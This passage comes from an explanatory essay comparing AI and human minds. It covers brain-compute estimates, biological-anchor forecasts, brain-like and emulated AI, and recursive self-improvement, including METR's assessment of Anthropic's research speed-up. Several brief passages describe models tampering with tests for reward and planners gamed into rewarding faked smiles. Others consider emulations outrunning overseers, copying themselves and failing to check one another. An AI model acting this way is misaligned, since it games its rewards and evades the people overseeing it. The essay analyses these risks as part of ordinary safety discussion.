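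Models without such training share some human biases. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found that language models, like people, judge the logic of an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Both are too ready to accept that if all flowers need water and roses need water, then roses must be flowers. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) gave models trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Earlier models tended to make the common human mistake of answering 10 cents, while the models behind ChatGPT mostly gave the right answer, 5 cents.

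Other mistakes come from the way language models learn. Tom McCoy and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher. GPT-4 got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when the message was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same.

Models' abilities are also more uneven than people's. Someone who does very well on one kind of intelligence test usually does fairly well on the others, so employers can learn something about a candidate's wider ability from an exam. GPT-5 is strong at mathematics, but its memory is worse than that of anyone with similar mathematical ability. A high score on a test designed for people therefore predicts an AI's performance on other tasks much less reliably than it predicts a person's.

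### What happens inside

Evidence about models' inner processes is scarce, and some of it suggests that they work quite differently from the way they describe. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined that its last digit was 5, and the two combined to give 95. When the model was asked how it had done this, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. People also give confident but false explanations of their own thinking, so the mismatch is not unique to machines, although the model's method of addition did differ from the usual human one.

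Astra's notes from the ARC-AGI-3 games look more like human reasoning. It invented a shorthand for each game to keep track of rules and plans, as an engineer might. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for changes to the lengths of moving parts. But the notes show what Astra stored, not how it found the rules, and ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that its best runs relied on. Copying the brain's design would be a more direct route to human-like reasoning than training on text.

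### Learning from few examples, and learning on the job

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has processed well over 100,000 times as much language. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks this comparison leaves out most of what a child learns from. He estimates that a four-year-old's brain has received about 10^14 bytes of visual information, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. By that measure, people don't use data so much more efficiently than models do, and they learn from a much richer source.

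Once trained, a model can learn from very little. Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did. An adult may therefore be a better comparison than a child, since the adults who tried those games also brought decades of experience to them. But models still appear to need huge amounts of prior training before they can learn this quickly.

Lasting learning is harder for models than learning within a conversation. Developers fix a model's parameters when training ends, so the model loses whatever it learned in a conversation once that conversation leaves its context window. Continued training does not solve the problem, because adjusting the parameters for new material tends to damage what they already encode, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers have relied on written notes, searchable records and longer contexts instead. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that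 these work very well for the length of a game, but an employee improves over months, through many small corrections that nobody writes down.

### Is more of the same enough?

LeCun has long argued that language models are a dead end. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, a chain of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. This implies that longer chains of thought should make answers worse, but they improve them, because reasoning models notice mistakes and go back. His other argument, that models trained on text lack a working understanding of the physical world, has held up better. In 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. Astra's mastery of small games with fixed rules doesn't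 show that this has changed.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, maintains that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. Astra's success at games it had never seen is strong evidence against the first claim. The second is harder to judge. When Astra could run code in one setup, it wrote its own maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements, which closely resembles the hybrid Marcus recommends. But it also reached 99.9% without running code, and no engineer had built the symbols in.

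Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, is a surprising critic of language models. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn what a person would say, not from the results of their own actions, and that they have no real goals. Large-scale reinforcement learning partly addresses this objection, because models now learn from success and failure during training, but his complaint that they stop learning once people start to use them still applies.

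Khoja and Hiscott make the best case on the other side in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They expected ordinary engineering to be enough to fix most of the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points. For example, models that did badly on visual reasoning puzzles scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the same puzzles as text, so the weakness was probably in perception. Astra's results fit that optimism well. Only continual learning seemed to need a breakthrough, perhaps one comparable to the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% on the Hendrycks scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

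Those dates are less well supported than the rest of the argument. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, which leaves no trend to extrapolate, so the essay *Continual Learning* considers AGI's arrival impossible to predict. The Hendrycks scale also does not measure judgement on ill-defined work, so a model could pass 95% on schedule and still mistake a result of its own faulty setup for a discovery. Hendrycks and colleagues did not intend the scale to predict automation.

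## Designs modelled on the human mind, and whether they would be safer

Training on text has given AI systems many human abilities, but not all of them. Developers could instead try to copy the brain. Some researchers hope that a brain-like AI would also have human motives, and so be safer than today's systems. Forecasters use the brain's computing power as a first guess at how much an AI would need to do everything a person can, because nothing else can yet do all of that.

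### The brain's computing power

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares four ways to estimate how many FLOP per second a computer would need to match the brain at any mental task. He gives most weight to one that counts signals between neurons.

A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. Each spike that arrives makes the next neuron a little more or less likely to fire. A computer that reproduced this signalling would do the neuron's share of the work, even if it ignored most of the chemistry inside the cell. The speed it needs is roughly

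FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the inputs to his estimate. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. One FLOP covers a simple model of a spike's effect, and 100 allows for complications. The low figures multiply to 10^13 FLOP/s and the high ones to 10^17. The computer must also work out when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons should fire, at 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range.

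Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21, though one very detailed model of a single neuron implies about 10^21 when scaled up to the whole brain. Landauer's bound sets a ceiling slightly above that, because the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second at body temperature. Estimates scaled up from the retina are less helpful, since they range from 10^12 to 10^20.

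Carlsmith compares his method to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. The old bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

An H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so by the central estimate a single chip already computes fast enough to match the brain. But its memory is much too small. Even at one byte per synapse, storing the brain's connections would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, or the memory of 1,250 to 12,500 such chips.

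### Turning the brain into a forecast

Training a system takes far more compute than running it. An image classifier Carlsmith mentions uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, but training it took a billion times as much. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used the brain to estimate the compute needed to *train* an AI that could transform the economy. She called her reference points biological anchors.

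Her lowest anchor is a human lifetime of learning. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Her highest is all the computation in the nervous systems of every animal since neurons evolved. In between are anchors for a neural network about as powerful as the brain:

training FLOP = FLOP/s to run the network × seconds per example × number of examples

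Cotra assumed roughly 10^16 FLOP/s and a little under 10^15 examples. If the network can learn from examples one second long, the total is about 10^31 FLOP. If it takes 1,000 seconds to tell whether each attempt worked, the total is about 10^34. She weighted the anchors by plausibility, projected how fast effective compute would grow, and got a median date in the 2050s.

That date now looks about twenty years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. A rise of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at her rate and less than 12 at the actual rate. (Her date was later than 2042 because she also expected spending growth to slow.) When John Crox put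 the measured rates into a later version of the model, it gave 2030.

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She then assumed even slower progress, reasoning that narrow benchmarks are easier to improve on than general ability, but efficiency has risen faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. She warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

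Cotra's method of adding up growth rates has held up well, but the data cannot yet show which anchor, if any, was right. Developers passed the lifetime anchor years ago, and Grok 4 used about 500 times that much compute without learning as a child does. Either today's training methods are very wasteful, or a child benefits from evolution as well as its own experience. Comparing a current model with the larger anchors requires converting its compute into 2020 terms. If efficiency has risen sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a 10^26 FLOP run now is equivalent to about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, close to the one-second anchor. If efficiency has risen threefold a year, the run is equivalent to only 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

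### Learning the way a brain learns

If Carlsmith is right, developers already have enough hardware for a brain-like AI but lack the design. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, described one possible design in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world, along with plans and habits. Genes largely determine the steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It produces hunger, pain, curiosity and social feelings, and uses them to reward or punish the learning subsystem.

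When a child touches a hot stove, the brainstem registers pain. The learning subsystem comes to predict that pain, and soon the thought of touching the stove is unpleasant enough to stop the child. An engineer could imitate this with a general learning algorithm and a set of built-in rewards. Byrnes expects the learning algorithm to be the simpler part, because the cortex has a similar structure throughout, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small specialised circuits.

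Social instincts are especially hard to copy. Genes can wire the tongue to the brainstem so that sugar is rewarding. But a child forms the idea "my friend is sad" after birth, in a pattern of connections that genes could not have specified. The brain still attaches a feeling to that idea. Byrnes has sketched ways this might work, but neuroscientists have not established the mechanism.

Byrnes's division of the brain is also open to dispute. Newborns prefer to look at face-like patterns, which some researchers take as a sign that the cortex has inborn knowledge. Byrnes attributes such preferences to the brainstem.

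### Planning with a model of the world

LeCun, whose criticism of language models came up in the last section, wants AI to work out the consequences of an action before taking it. In the design he proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a learned world model predicts the next state of the world, s, from the current state and a possible action. A cost module scores each predicted state, and the system looks for the series of actions with the lowest

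total cost = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

The system carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. The world model predicts a compressed description of each scene instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details that don't matter, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

Meta tested part of this design in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The model learned from more than a million hours of video, then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts. Its plans covered seconds of movement, and nobody has shown that the method works for plans lasting days.

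LeCun argues that such a system would be safer because engineers could add fixed cost terms as guardrails, which it would have to account for in every plan. But these terms are hard to choose. If the cost falls whenever the people in view look happy, a plan that gets them to fake a smile scores as well as one that helps them. Byrnes has made a similar objection, but his own design has the same weakness, because its safety depends on rewards that nobody yet knows how to write.

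### Copying a particular brain

Whole-brain emulation would avoid that problem by copying a person's motives along with everything else. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described the procedure in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and scan them. Software would turn the images into a model of the neurons and their connections, and a computer would run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running it would take about 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of simple spiking neurons, and 10^22 if the model included detailed electrical behaviour inside each cell.

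A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation gives them for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report that it could not.

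The table shows how far researchers have got with five species.

| | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete brains of both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
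| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex | About a million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples, in patients |

Mapping has become much cheaper. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. Recording is harder to scale up because it requires a living brain, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

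In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, with a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from the same month, explains how the system worked. Every 15 milliseconds, a simplified model of the fly's 140,000 brain neurons received signals from the virtual world. Eon read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and translated it into commands such as "walk forward". Ready-made controllers then moved the virtual body's legs. A script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

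Lifelike movement is poor evidence of emulation. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a roundworm's nervous system to the virtual body of a fly, and after reinforcement learning the fly walked. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agrees in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly is not a full copy.

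A better fly model is now possible. Eon had no model of the nerve cord, which is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord and coordinates its legs. The map of the male fly published in September 2026 covers both the brain and the nerve cord, more than 166,000 neurons in all, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

Even a perfect wiring map would leave out how a brain learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, argues that this is the main uncertainty. Most existing models keep the strength of every synapse fixed, so they cannot form memories. To find the rules that govern learning, researchers would need to watch individual synapses change over hours or days, but the only methods that show synapses in enough detail across a whole brain destroy the tissue. Antidepressants, stress and lack of sleep affect learning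 through chemistry that current models omit. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might behave like the original person for a few minutes and then drift away from that behaviour, as if drugged.

The largest attempt at human scale was a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, which had 86 billion simplified neurons and used 14,000 GPUs. It ran at 1/120th of real speed, and the researchers had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, describes the simulation in *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press, 2026). He suggests that the first convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and that a human one could follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. Schons also expects the first human emulation to combine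 data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of any one person.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a quicker approach, a plan at Stanford to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The model might predict brain activity well, but unless it also reproduced the brain's mechanisms, it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

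### Would a human-like mind be easier to align?

Schons took up emulation partly because he hoped that AI with human patterns of thought would share human values. He writes in his essay for Asimov Press that he is now less certain, given how fast AI is developing.

It is reasonable to hope that AI modelled on the human mind would be safer. People can leave most of an instruction unsaid because they divide up the world in similar ways. Someone who asks a helper to tidy a room, for example, does not have to add that the passport on the desk should stay out of the bin. In *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2023), Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths tested whether such similarity helps machines. They measured how closely 491 computer vision models agreed with people about which images are alike. The models that agreed most were good at learning new categories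 from a few examples, and they coped better with misleading or unfamiliar images. But the models that agreed least also learned quickly, and those in the middle did worst.

In a later study with Andrea Wynn, they had artificial agents learn by trial and error which actions people consider moral. Agents that judged similarity more as people do learned faster and took fewer immoral actions while learning. This would be useful in a system that has to learn what its users find acceptable. However, the experimenters rewarded the agents for moral choices, so the study shows that human-like concepts make values easier to learn, but not whether an agent would care about those values without the reward.

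Social instincts could supply that motive. Most people care about their friends, and many keep promises even when nobody is watching. Humans are the only general intelligences known to do this, which is a good reason to study how their brains produce such behaviour. People also have a lifetime of practice at following each other's reasoning, which would help them oversee a human-like AI. But the AI's similarity to humans would also make it better at misleading them.

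Human motives are a weaker safeguard when someone has great power. Stalin and Mao, for example, each caused millions of deaths. Ordinary people behave fairly well partly because they depend on others, can be punished and eventually die. An emulation could escape some of these limits by running faster than its overseers or copying itself. Copies would be poor at checking each other because they would start with the same loyalties and blind spots.

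The first emulations would be slow and expensive. The LessWrong memo estimates that each would need about 20,000 H100s, cost $40,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 of them. These limits make a sudden takeover by copied minds unlikely, but they also undermine the plan of copying trusted people to supervise AI. The memo adds that researchers can inspect and test language models far more thoroughly than they could a scanned person. That person might also come out of the process confused or insane.

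Those numbers depend on simulating the brain in detail. If engineers could reproduce the same thinking with Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, emulations would be hundreds of times cheaper to run and the danger from copies would return.

Research on the brain could also produce capable AI long before it produces a safe copy of a person. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that work on brain emulation might first lead to machines that use the brain's methods but lack human motives. This could happen because, on Byrnes's account, companies have an obvious commercial reason to copy the learning subsystem but much less reason to work out the instincts that make people care about each other. He compares the likely result to a highly capable psychopath.

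The size of this risk depends on how much AI developers learn from neuroscience. Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed to the male fly map, thinks the fly's nervous system could suggest principles for more efficient AI, according to Live Science. But neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress, and by the memo's rough estimate, an extra $100 million for emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The risk would grow if progress with language models stalled and companies turned to the brain for new ideas.

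### Language models and the "alien mind"

Today's language models have acquired many human concepts without copying the brain. Pachocki nevertheless recalls, in OpenAI's essay on perplexity, calling the pretrained model "an alien mind". He meant that its abilities are hard to predict before developers draw out the ones they want. Such a model can write about grief in familiar words, but it learned them by predicting text rather than by growing up or losing someone.

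Language models have been trained on an enormous amount of writing about human values but lack the mechanisms that give people those values, whereas the psychopathic, brain-like AI that Byrnes fears would learn as humans do but lack their social instincts. The memo treats the language models' training as an advantage. If a model already contains a detailed picture of what people value, alignment researchers gain little by scanning someone's brain to get another.

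The picture does not guarantee good conduct, though. Pretraining teaches a model to continue many kinds of writing, including what liars and tyrants say. A model trained on thousands of discussions of cheating can correctly label tampering with a test as dishonest and still tamper with one when that earns a reward.

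## When AI does the research that improves AI

Larger training runs, longer thinking and brain-like designs all depend on research done by people. In 1965 I. J. Good considered what would happen if machines took over that research.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself. That machine could then do the same. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

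The weak point in Good's argument is the assumption that each machine will quickly design a better one. If the easiest improvements come first, a machine might need one year to design its successor, and the successor might need three years to design the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes this objection and adds that a shortage of some other input, such as chips or data, could also stall the process. But Good's starting point, a machine that surpasses people at everything, is more demanding than it has to be, since AI can speed up AI research long before then.

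### When progress speeds up by itself

Economists describe research with an equation that makes the objection precise:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × R^c

A is the level of AI software, for example its algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent c measures how much extra effort helps, and it is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × R^c ÷ A^b. If research effort stays the same, growth slows as A rises.

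Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that better software lets the same chips do proportionally more of it. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(c−b). Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−c) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if c is greater than b. In the table, c is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | b = 0.5 | b = 1.1 |
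|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth | 1.8 months | 78 months |
| All ten (about 1,000×) | 4.7 years | 30 years |

In the first case, all the doublings together would never take more than 5.3 years, however many there were. A would become infinite at that point, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives two likely reasons. AI might improve only one of two processes that training needs, until the other accounts for nearly all the cost. Some improvements also have low ceilings. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. The result would be a temporary growth spurt, although a spurt of ten doublings would still be enormous.

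### How strong is the feedback?

Nobody can measure b and c separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If efficiency and research effort have both been growing steadily, c/b is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that both tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, exactly the boundary between the two cases. Because estimates of past efficiency gains vary widely, the true ratio could easily be on either side.

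That ratio would determine whether progress sustains itself if AI supplied all the research effort. People still supply much of it, so the paper also estimates how much a better model raises research productivity. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point. The paper's rough estimate is 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which would raise productivity only about 1.5-fold. By this estimate, AI is speeding up its own improvement, but not yet enough for progress to sustain itself. The effect has been getting stronger, though, and the 9% relies on what engineers say about their own productivity.

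These models treat research effort as a single quantity, so they imply, implausibly, that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that on this assumption some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do. Progress then requires AI to become both more efficient, so that the same chips do more research, and more capable, so that it can take over more of the tasks. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks left to people would eventually limit progress, and if it only became more capable, the same amount of computing would have to cover more and more tasks.

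Each condition has a rate of return, which must be above 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happens in 49% of the simulations. The share is zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The 49% therefore mostly reflects how little anyone outside the companies knows about efficiency. Tadepalli also leaves out an important obstacle by counting only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments.

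### Could a shortage of experiments hold it back?

A million AI researchers might have a million ideas for training a better model, but they would need chips to test them. Many sceptics think this would stop an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research as a combination of thinking and experiments. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other.

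Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally at first, and AI then supplies a hundred times as much thinking while the compute for experiments stays the same. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises about 35-fold. If σ is 0.5, it not quite doubles, and no amount of additional thinking could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives σ = 2.58. But the largest models also grew. When they instead counted experiments near the scale of the largest models, each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, and their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing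 without extra experiments.

So the same data support both sides, and neither value of σ deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute that year was nearer nine to one. The error doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the estimate for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

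Tom Davidson, whose summary of the dispute Whitfill and Wu cite, is among those who take a software explosion seriously. They reply that researchers can change how they experiment. Better researchers choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

The second reply works only if the experiments stay the same size. If a company uses its better algorithms to build more capable models, and has to test new ideas on models nearly as capable, its chips can run only as many experiments as before. The first reply is stronger. A company that can trust results from runs a thousandth the size of its largest model can do a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-size run. But to remove the bottleneck permanently, AI would have to keep getting better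 at drawing conclusions from small runs. Gundlach and colleagues' findings are a reason to doubt that it could, since a small test would have understated the transformer's advantage.

All these calculations assume a fixed number of chips, but companies are still buying many more each year. Even if the pessimistic estimate is right, a shortage of experiments would for now limit how much progress can accelerate but would not stop it.

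### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the report at length.

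METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR's staff judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept adding compute, but no faster than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, which METR calls very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it alone has raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old rate.

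METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. An obvious candidate is large-scale reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist suspected. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. Anthropic had calculated an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

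The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check. This matters a great deal for predicting the effect on the economy, but perhaps less for predicting how much AI speeds up its own improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow abilities, such as optimising an algorithm, from the broad ones that most jobs require, and only the narrow ones need to improve for AI research to accelerate. However, AI research also takes judgement about which questions to pursue, which the index hardly measures.

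The public cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

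METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. It was at least willing to contradict Anthropic. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which also read a private version, concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

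METR saw no evidence that a lack of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, at least in the short term. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

### How much of the work AI does

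Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of its research and development work. Its staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. McCandlish summarizes the findings as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training without people.

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and the typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. On the hardest and vaguest programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI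 builds itself* also describes a test of reproducing published research, on which AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to near-perfect scores 15 months later.

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, so in July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the increase does imply. Engineers would have produced even more code if AI had made it both very quick to write and very useful, and less if AI had done neither. That leaves two possibilities: writing code may have become at least 23 times faster, with researchers using most of the time saved for other work, or the speed-up may be smaller and the extra code more valuable. Kwa calculated that in either case the typical researcher at Anthropic is plausibly more than twice as productive.

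Staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, those using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. It had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, as it set out in its review. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment with experienced programmers in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. When some of the same programmers took part in a later study, METR estimated that AI cut their time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The true saving may have been larger, because programmers who relied heavily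 on AI tended to drop out or leave out the tasks where it helped most.

Productivity gains also speed up overall progress by less than their full amount, because research needs compute as well as labour. In spring 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that researchers' true productivity had risen about 1.6-fold and the pace of progress about 1.2-fold as a result. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar estimate of about 1.15. On Todd's figures, the pace rises roughly as the 0.4 power of productivity, so a fourfold productivity gain would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and a 12-fold gain about 2.7 times as fast.

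This rule is crude, but it helps interpret METR's result. If AI really has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster, the rule implies that the company's researchers are now roughly four times as productive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold gain very unlikely at that point, and said that anyone who believed in one should expect advanced AI much sooner.

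### Forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

The AI Futures Model simulates how AI might automate AI research. According to Todd, in spring 2026 the model, using forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median settings, projected that a rapid takeoff would start in about two years, around 2028. Kwa had built a simpler version with eight parameters in February, and METR's *Notes* reports that it projected 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

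People inside the companies give similar or earlier dates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that he saw a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028, according to Futu. OpenAI reports strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028. Thezvi quotes a comment Todd made when METR's assessment appeared. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

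These forecasts cover more than one kind of event. AI could do nearly all the research without setting off an explosion if b is greater than c. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario in which AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction, so a company of 100 people could do the work of 100,000. That would be a huge change even if progress then stopped accelerating.

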